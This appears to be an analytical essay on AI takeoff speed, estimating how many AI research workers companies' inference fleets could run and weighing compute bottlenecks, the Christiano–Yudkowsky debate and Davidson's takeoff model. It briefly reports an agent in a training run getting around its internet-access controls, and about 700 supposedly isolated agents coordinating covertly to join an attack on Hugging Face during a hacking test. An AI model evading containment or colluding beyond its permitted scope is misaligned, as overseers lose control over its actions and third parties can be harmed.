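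Safety concerns also delayed OpenAI's internal work. In August the company stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. That wording covers much more than the pause in training that most press coverage described. A model doing research has to run programs and open files, so a pause like this would stop nearly all the useful work a company's internal copies do, however many chips were available.

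OpenAI imposed these delays on itself. A developer might shorten them if it thought a rival was a month behind, or lengthen them if its new model was much more capable. Experience in 2026 suggests allowing about a month for a new model to reach customers, and less for it to reach the company's own staff if nothing goes wrong.

### Applying the shares to OpenAI's fleet

The table below shows how many workers OpenAI could run if it moved 10%, 50% or 100% of the 0.87 million H100e it uses for serving to copies of a human-level model. The columns use the previous section's figures for the compute needed to run each copy.

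| Share that switches | H100e | Same cost as GPT-5 | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87,000 | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 13,000 |
| 50% | 435,000 | 6.5 million | 650,000 | 65,000 |
| 100% | 870,000 | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |

OpenAI could probably free 10% of its fleet within days by using spare capacity in quiet hours and giving its free users a smaller model. To free 50%, it would have to give many paying customers a worse service or none, and it would want a good reason for losing that much revenue. Switching the whole fleet to internal work would mean closing ChatGPT. If OpenAI instead offered the new model to its customers, all the chips could be running it after a month or so, but the customers would decide how much of that capacity went to professional work.

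Renting more computing power looks easier than raising the share of the fleet that switches from 10% to 50%. A site the size of Colossus 1 would add about a third as much computing power as OpenAI's whole serving fleet, without turning away any users. Assuming a tenfold running cost, it could run about 450,000 more workers. This would take a month or two if the site's owner has spare chips, and about three months if it first has to give another tenant notice.

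For the first few weeks, the best assumption seems to be that 10% of the fleet switches. If the model takes 10 to 100 times as much compute to run as GPT-5, that gives between 13,000 and 130,000 workers. These figures leave out OpenAI's research chips, including the ones that have just finished training the model, because chips running copies of the model can't also run experiments. Even 13,000 workers would be a very large research staff for one company if they all worked on AI.

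## Estimating what the extra workers would achieve

OpenAI could have run 13,000 to 130,000 workers on a tenth of its serving chips. That many extra workers would barely change world economic statistics, but in AI research they would outnumber the roughly 10,000 people the leading developers employ.

### Workers spread across the economy

Even 13 million workers, the count for OpenAI's whole serving fleet at GPT-5's running cost, would add less than 0.4% to the world's workforce. They would do professional work, which pays better than most jobs, and they could be concentrated in a single field such as programming. But employers would have to find uses for them, and firms have so far been slow to benefit much from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had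 not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Output could still grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI bases this argument on the fact that a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it likes. Twice as many chips running the model produce twice the output. Twice as much training compute gives a better model, which gets more done on each chip. If I is the compute used to run the model and T the compute used to train it:

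output = constant × I × T^c

The exponent c describes the trade-off between training compute and running compute. A developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs 10^c times as much running compute to do the same work. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and the rates that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for language tasks imply a value between 1 and 2. At c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

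By this rule, a company whose chips grew fourfold in a year, as Epoch AI expected OpenAI's to do in 2026, could produce 16 times as much AI work by the end of that year. This assumes the price of AI work stays the same, but it would surely fall if one company offered 16 times as much. The trade between training and running compute also stops working after a few factors of ten, and no amount of training will let a model generate a token with less than about one FLOP.

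Epoch AI also considered an imaginary economy in which AIs make computer chips, using half for training and half to make more chips. Each doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles training compute, which doubles the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating. In this economy, chips never wear out and nothing else is scarce. Real chips need factories, which take years to build. If there is a faster route, it is for AI researchers to develop better software for the chips already installed.

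### Why AI research needs more than researchers

AI researchers mostly find out what works by trying it. To test an idea for a better training method, they train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Every test takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its models and the other 90% for experiments. If a company adds 100,000 AI workers but no chips, the new workers have at most the same number of experiments to share.

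Economists would describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any mix of inputs. The usual one here is:

speed of progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute means experiment compute, and labour means research work by people or AIs. Both equal 1 today, so the speed of progress is also 1. The weight α measures the importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Researchers usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is 1 or more, enough labour can always make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, compute limits the speed of progress, no matter how many workers there are or how clever or fast they are.

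Davidson used this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving the two inputs equal weight. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got two very different answers. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical company with 1,300 researchers, where 13,000 AI workers would be a tenfold increase in labour and 130,000 a hundredfold increase. It holds experiment compute fixed and sets α to one half.

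| σ | Where the value comes from | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting all research compute | 4.6 times faster | 35 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | The usual neutral assumption | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's own range | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | About the figure for American manufacturing | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
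| 0.5 | Near the low end of economists' estimates | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting only large experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most rows are within a factor of three of each other with ten times the labour, but with a hundred times the labour, the top row is nearly 18 times the 0.5 row. How well labour replaces compute therefore matters much more if the first human-level model takes little compute to run.

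Equal weights may also overstate the effect of extra labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With α at two thirds and σ at 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress 3.1 times instead of 6, and the maximum speedup falls from 32 to 7.6.

### How well labour can replace compute

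Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies reacted to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies should buy much more of it per employee if the two inputs replace each other easily. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute per employee rose about 2.6% for every 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages, which gives a σ of 2.58.

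Whitfill and Wu then considered that a growing company might need larger experiments. A trick that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so progress may depend on the number of experiments close in size to the company's biggest training run. The biggest runs have grown so fast that experiments near their size have become more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

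Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Once the calculation also controls for training compute, prices can explain only headcount, so one would expect a σ close to zero whatever its true value. Whitfill and Wu warn that the large-experiment estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The higher estimate is also shaky, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, and a σ below 1 implies a ceiling.

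Davidson quotes Epoch AI's argument, based on the manufacturing figure, that a takeoff driven by software alone would fizzle out before making AI even ten times more efficient. He thinks factories are a poor guide. Economists estimate σ from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, probably because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI workers might do that in days or weeks. The factory studies also don't cover workers who get smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

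Davidson's most important reply is about experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same model with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments with the same number of chips. A sceptic can answer that only large experiments count, and that their size grows along with the largest models. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If the sceptic were right, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

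This is good evidence against a σ of zero. It is weaker evidence about how far labour can go alone, since research staff and total compute were both growing quickly throughout that decade. Research by Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that a lack of compute could hold researchers back. It found that algorithms for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If the best new ideas only help very large models, small experiments will miss many of them, and a company with a fixed number of chips might find better algorithms that it lacks the compute to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have looked for ideas that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. AI workers with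 a fixed fleet would have a reason to look for ideas that suit smaller models.

Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Whether the speed-up would feed itself

A company that triples its pace of research gets one fast year, but a takeoff also requires the improvements to make the AI workers better or more numerous fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Researchers summarise this as the returns to research, r, which is 1 if doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the software. Each round of improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, while progress slows down again if r is below 1.

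Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). These estimates apply if AI labour can supply all research effort. If compute instead accounts for two thirds of research and σ is 1, extra labour has only a third of the effect. This cuts the estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set one off.

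Ho and Whitfill don't put much weight on their own numbers. They measured research effort in language models by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields, such as an image recognition technique that language models now depend on. Measuring the AI companies' own staff and compute instead misses academic work. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise r. The formula also implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, when they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill want companies to run trials, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing who discovers more.

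*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves experiment compute to later work. Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimate about a 60% chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

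### How AI 2027 divides the fleet

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 describes how a company might divide its chips once AI does the research. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess. The figures are shares of the leading company's compute, which he expects to grow from about 4 million H100e in 2026 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027.

| Use | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
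| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Running the AI researchers uses only 6% of the fleet. Dean expected that a larger share would produce more research labour than the company's experiments could use. The forecast's summary describes the workforce as about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, but its detailed table lists 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens a second each. At ten tokens a second per person, the table's figures equal about 26 million people working around the clock, about half as many as the summary implies.

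Dean assumed that these copies would run on a chip that did not yet exist, designed by the leading company and with 200 times an H100's memory speed. He calculated how 1,000 of these chips would run a model with ten trillion weights. With one set of weights on each chip and as many users as would fit in memory, they could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. With each set of weights spread over ten chips and serving only ten users at a time, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but produces only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. Dean's forecast falls between these extremes, and its later figures also assume that the model shrinks to two trillion weights while getting smarter.

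In Dean's scenario, AI speeds up research 4-fold in early 2027, 50-fold by the third quarter and 2,000-fold by the end of the year. In the production function with equal weights, a 2,000-fold speed-up with fixed compute is possible only if σ is at least 0.92. That is higher than the manufacturing estimate but within Davidson's range.

If Dean is right about the 6%, the chips that serve customers are much less useful for running workers than the previous sections might suggest. A tenth of OpenAI's serving chips was 5% of its whole fleet at the end of 2025, close to his 6%. The other nine tenths would be useful mainly for experiments and for generating training data, but whether a company should use them that way depends on σ. The next table takes the tenfold running cost, at which a tenth of the serving chips supplies 130,000 workers, and compares three uses for the rest. It assumes for simplicity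 that OpenAI's other 0.87 million H100e all run experiments.

| Use of the other 90% of serving chips | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep serving customers | 35 times faster | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Run ten times as many workers | 330 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Run experiments | 37 | 14 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

When labour can easily replace compute, the company does far better by running more workers, and Dean's 6% would be a waste of the fleet. At the bottom of Davidson's range, running more workers and running experiments are about equally good. Experiments are the better use only when substitution is harder than that, and then the whole serving fleet gives a speed-up of about seven times, well short of an explosion. The 330 shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from applying a formula fitted to ordinary changes in staffing to a thousandfold increase in labour.

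### What AI did for AI research in 2026

OpenAI gave the most detailed account of its own research in September. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

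An agent that runs for an hour doesn't necessarily do an hour's worth of work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, with the tasks sorted by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did little of the high-level planning.

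If an agent's hour did equal a person's, research labour would have grown about fourfold, and the production function would predict progress 1.8 times as fast with σ at 0.71 and 2.3 times as fast with σ at 2.58. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research accurately enough to tell those two apart. OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown a lot too, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the agents from that of the extra compute.

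The post contains a hint that experiment compute is scarce. When OpenAI restricted its internal work on Astra in August, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

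Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times faster if the rest went at the old pace and each step had to wait for the one before. Claude presumably also helps with much of the other 74%, so the true gain could be larger.

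Something similar happened in software generally, because writing code was only one of the things limiting programmers' output. MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, to ask whether AI's help was already enough to keep progress accelerating with no extra people or chips. Software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so they assumed that 1% more effort brings 1% more efficiency. Data from past models suggest that a model scores one point higher for roughly every 15% increase in effective training compute. A one-point improvement must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15% to produce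 the next point, or the feedback loop dies out.

They compared this with Anthropic's record. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation also assumes that a gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by the same proportion. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's spending shares suggest, the gain falls to about 3% per point.

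The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort was still growing threefold a year, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than they assumed but software progress isn't, the threshold is higher than 15%. In the other direction, the gain per point has been rising, and later points probably contributed much more than early ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that the threshold hasn't been reached, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

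Some of the 2026 evidence concerns judgement, which affects substitution because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human research decisions, in which Claude models released in 2025 beat the people half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If that continues, σ could be higher than the companies' past behaviour suggests, because only people were choosing the experiments then.

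### Thousands of copies of the same researcher

All these calculations treat AI workers as separate people, but they would be copies of one model or a few, which has some advantages. A company can copy its best AI researcher as easily as its worst, and the survey Davidson cites suggests that a staff of only top researchers would be very valuable. Copies need no hiring or training, and they can pass on everything they have learned by writing it down.

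AI agents can also organise themselves. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But the agents had one clear target, which is easier to organise around than months of open-ended research.

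Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Whitfill and Wu account for this duplication with an exponent λ on research effort. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort would count as only a tenfold one. They don't estimate λ, and human research teams wouldn't be much of a guide to it, because people with different training are less likely to try the same thing.

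Copies have the same problem when they check each other's work. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If three human reviewers miss errors independently, about one in a thousand gets past all of them. If three copies miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through, and adding a hundred more copies won't help. A company can reduce the problem by mixing models from different developers or giving copies different instructions, but models trained on much the same text may still miss many of the same errors.

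A weakness that all the copies share can also limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute and the copies reduce their part's share to almost nothing, total compute falls by about half and then stops falling. They expect AI to be better at improving things that are quick to check, such as the speed at which a model runs, than at designing new kinds of model, which take large experiments to test. AI research would then advance in spurts, each lasting until the part that AI does badly becomes the bottleneck.

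## Judging whether early investment makes takeoff faster or slower

A hundred thousand new AI researchers would affect takeoff speed most if they all started in the same week. Whether they do depends on how much of their work the previous model could already do on the same chips.

### How big the last step is

The safety researcher Paul Christiano expects the last step to incredibly capable AI to be small, because someone will build a slightly worse AI first. He argues that competing companies will build the slightly worse one because it will also be worth a fortune. He therefore forecasts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even his "slow" takeoff includes growth about six times faster than today's.

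Lukas Finnveden reached a similar conclusion by estimating token output. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, he estimated that the computing power of a training run using a large fraction of the world's chips could instead generate at least 20 million tokens a second, enough to run 2 million copies at ten tokens a second each. Companies would have this capacity while their models were still worse than experts, so he expected AI to change the world first through large amounts of mediocre or specialised thinking.

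Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff, thinks arguments like these move too easily from similar technology to similar results. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about it at length in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had gone through Christiano's essay section by section. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a nuclear reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each one causes. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 splits. With a factor of 0.999, it has died out after 10,000 rounds. With a factor of 1.001, it has reached about 22 million splits per round. The two reactors are nearly identical machines. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI would behave in the same way, with a mediocre version existing perhaps a month, or an hour, before a great one. (The returns to research, r,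 have a similar threshold at 1.)

His other main example was the chimpanzee, which has at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answered that whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a chimpanzee's brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants. A similar small change might exist for AI, and no amount of commercial effort on weaker systems would remove it.

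Yudkowsky also thought the economy has its own thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years, so a company might own a nearly decisive system and earn almost nothing from it. In that case, the fleet would not already be running slightly weaker AI workers when the decisive model arrived.

Christiano expected takeoff to be continuous partly because of early investment. He expected large jumps mainly in fields where nobody had spent much, such as the game of Go, where individual programmers had written the best programs until DeepMind assembled a large team. In a crowded field, the leading project has already made the easy improvements. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars before anyone built a decisive system. He argued that if that system could improve itself enormously in a day, some system years earlier could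 have done it in a month and would have taken off first. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from $100 billion of research spending in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky said that trillions of dollars of investment before human-level AI, with revenues to match, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Investment has so far moved in the direction Christiano expected. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and OpenAI alone expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. But he underestimated revenue. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, might soon be earning less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives at most about $320 million after five years. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $21 billion in one quarter of 2026. That figure covers all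 of Anthropic's products, so the comparison is loose, but growth on that scale is less smooth than he expected. Neither man's forecast covered what happens at human level, and smooth growth up to that point wouldn't show whether there is a threshold there.

### The last missing skills

A threshold like Yudkowsky's could lie in the way jobs are put together rather than in the AI's design. Suppose AI can do 90% of a researcher's work in almost no time and a person has to do the rest. Each researcher then gets through about ten times as much work, but the company can't go beyond that without hiring people, however many chips it has. Once AI can do the last 10%, only the number of chips limits how many AI workers the company can run.

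The table applies this to the hypothetical company with 1,300 researchers.

| Share of the job AI can do | Work per researcher | Work of the whole staff, in people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 2 times as much | 2,600 |
| 90% | 10 times | 13,000 |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 |
| 100% | No limit from people | As many as the chips can run |

The size of the jump from automating the last skills depends on how many AI workers the chips can run. A tenth of OpenAI's serving chips could run about 130,000 workers if each needed ten times as much computing power as GPT-5. In that case, going from 90% to 100% automation would multiply the workforce by ten, but going from 99% to 100% would add nothing, because 1,300 people could already keep all those chips busy at 99%. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-5, the chips could run only 13,000, and the company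 would already have the full benefit at 90%. A first model that needs more computing power therefore weakens the threshold argument as well as reducing the number of copies.

How quickly companies move through the 90s matters just as much. AI's share of research work seemed to be rising in steps during 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers' technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. Christiano expected this kind of partial replacement. But people still set the research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If those interventions all turn out to depend on the same skill, one improved model might supply it.

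### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy calculates the length of a takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the changes within a year if they made it a priority. The period therefore starts before human-level AI and ends about when it arrives. Davidson expected the next stage, from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, to take less than a year.

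Each of his milestones has two conditions. AI must have the skill to do the tasks, and the world must have enough chips to run copies in place of everyone now doing them. Suppose the world's cognitive work takes the equivalent of a billion people (an invented number). The 20% milestone then requires 200 million AI workers. The chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 could run 175–230 million if each needed as much computing power as GPT-5, which is just about enough. If each worker needed ten times that computing power, the chips could run only a tenth as many, so even a sufficiently skilled model arriving then would not have reached the milestone.

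Davidson thought it reasonable to assume, as a simplification, that enough copies of an AI could run soon after it gained human-level skill. But his model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, which leaves a long time to make the chips for those copies. The sooner human-level AI arrives, the less safe the assumption is.

Davidson used effective compute to measure the distance between AI able to do 20% of tasks and AI able to do all of them. Effective compute is the computing power of the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of its software. His best guess was that the distance was a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible. Effective compute can grow because software improves, chips get cheaper, or companies spend more on a single run.

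Early investment affects the last of these. In a simple version of the model with no help from AI, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year. Growth then falls to about 2.5-fold, because companies can't keep raising the share of the world's chips used in one training run. Crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes just under six years at the first rate and ten at the second. If companies have used up the increase in their share before the gap begins, they cross all of it at the lower rate. The slow-takeoff reading claims that heavy early spending leaves less to spend later, and in this model the difference is about four years.

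Davidson's simple version used an average speed and gave a takeoff of eight years. Adding bottlenecks lengthened this to about 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and the economy shortened it to about five. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, with 10% of simulations taking 0.8 years or less and 10% taking 12.5 or more. He then adjusted the results by judgement for sudden jumps, which the model couldn't represent, and for delays, which it ignored. He kept the median at three years but widened the range, giving a 10% chance of a takeoff lasting about four months or less.

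The simulations that took less than a year mostly combined a small gap with a large unused share of the world's chips. That combination is still possible. If OpenAI used a tenth of its fleet for one training run at the end of 2025, the run had 1.1–1.5% of the world's running chips. Using its whole fleet would multiply that by ten, and using every running chip in the world would multiply it by about 70 to 90, which covers nearly two of Davidson's four factors of ten. No company could get all those chips, and many of them sit in small clusters with slow links that suit serving better than training. But a company could conceivably get a tenfold increase from its own chips, mostly by moving them from other work. An inference fleet could therefore help cause a fast takeoff before any copies of a human-level model exist, if its owner uses it for one very large final training run.

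### How large the fleet is on arrival

Suppose that anyone can build a human-level model once they have enough computing power, so that the last step is something a company buys. Let C be the number of operations the training run needs, s the share of the company's fleet that does the training, T the length of the run in seconds, and F the speed of the whole fleet in operations per second. The run performs s × F × T operations, so it can finish only when:

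F = C ÷ (s × T)

A training run of 10^27 operations would use about 33 times the 3 × 10^25 that Davidson assumed for GPT-4. To finish it in 100 days on 10% of a fleet, the whole fleet must be able to deliver 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second, which takes about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) running at full speed. Training runs don't reach full speed, and at the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI uses in a worked example, the fleet needs 3.9 million H100e. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and at fourfold growth a year it would pass 3.9 million about seven months later.

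The formula doesn't include the date of the investment. If one company reaches 3.9 million H100e in 2026 and another in 2029, and both start training as soon as they can, each has 3.9 million when its model is ready. In this simple case, early investment brings the model forward by three years but doesn't change the size of the deployment overhang.

The share s has a big effect, though. The table keeps C at 10^27 and T at 100 days.

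| Share of the fleet used for the training run | Fleet needed at full speed | Fleet needed at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 million H100e | 0.77 million |
| 20% | 0.58 million | 1.9 million |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 3.9 million |
| 5% | 2.3 million | 7.7 million |
| 2% | 5.8 million | 19 million |

A company that puts half its chips into the decisive run finishes with a tenth as many chips as one that puts in 5%. OpenAI was probably nearer to 5% in 2024, when research took somewhat more than half its compute and final training runs used an estimated 10% of that research compute. A large business serving customers lowers s, the share of chips in the decisive run, because the company keeps most of its chips for other work. Investment that mainly buys serving chips therefore enlarges the deployment overhang, but a smaller s also delays when the company can train the model.

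Early investment makes takeoff proportionally faster, however, if the last step is something a researcher discovers. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes this possibility as a single key insight that takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. Suppose someone has that insight in 2027 and it works on whatever chips are available. One company has 2 million H100e by then, and another that invested three times as much has 6 million. If half of each fleet serves customers, a tenth of that half switches to the new AI, and each AI worker needs ten times the computing power of GPT-5, the first company gets about 150,000 workers and the second about 450,000.

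Real discoveries fall somewhere between these cases. Researchers find most ideas by running experiments, so tripling the fleet probably brings the insight forward to a date when the company has fewer chips than it would have owned by 2027. If the idea always arrived after a fixed number of experiments, it would behave almost like a training run, and the size of the fleet on arrival would again depend little on when the money came. Early investment therefore makes takeoff faster only if running more experiments does little to bring the idea forward.

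Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds something like the view that progress is bought with computing power. In *An Alien Mind*, an OpenAI post of September 2026, he wrote that progress in machine intelligence broadly comes from increasing computing power, and that this is why OpenAI had sought much more of it since about 2017. OpenAI has promoted this idea to investors for years, but forecasts based on it also have a good record. The o1 model is a partial exception because its gain came from a new method, though that method also took more compute to run, which reduced the number of copies a fleet could run.

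### Cheaper software and late money

The simple case kept C fixed, but software improvements reduce the computing power needed for training. Suppose a human-level model takes 10^28 operations to train today and software cuts that requirement threefold a year, about the rate Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Two companies each have 1.2 million H100e, enough at full speed for a training run of 10^27 operations, with s and T as before. The first grows its fleet fourfold a year and the second 1.5-fold.

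Fleet growth and software progress together multiply the first company's effective compute by 12 a year, so it closes the tenfold gap in 11 months, with 4.2 million H100e. The second company's effective compute grows 4.5 times a year, so it closes the gap in 18 months, with 2.1 million. The heavier investor arrives seven months earlier with twice as many chips. Less software progress has happened by then, so its AI researchers probably have more easy improvements left to find. On this calculation, early investment makes takeoff faster even when the last step comes from buying chips, though by a factor of two rather than ten. The difference shrinks if the extra chips also speed up software research.

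The calculation assumes that the second company spends steadily. The slow reading worries about a company that spends almost nothing until it learns that human-level AI is within reach and then spends everything. Building the fleet at that point would take a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the delay between planning a new model and deploying it grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in the scale of investment:

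| Investment in computing | Main obstacle | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

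xAI built the first Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, and work on permits can start before the money arrives. But a late investor who wanted a million chips in new buildings would usually wait a year or more for them. Other companies would be releasing models in the meantime, so the late money would produce a steep climb rather than a one-day jump.

That delay disappears if somebody else has already built the fleet, as SpaceX had when Anthropic rented Colossus 1. A newcomer with a decisive idea, or a government, could rent any data centre that the industry builds for today's models without waiting for a factory. Early investment by the industry therefore uses up the investment overhang of the companies doing the spending but makes it easier for anyone else to expand suddenly.

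### The argument over chips and pausing

Three years before Pachocki's post, OpenAI had used overhang as a reason to move fast. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman compared four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and said that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest. He wrote that shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and that they would probably slow the takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". But the essay also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important.

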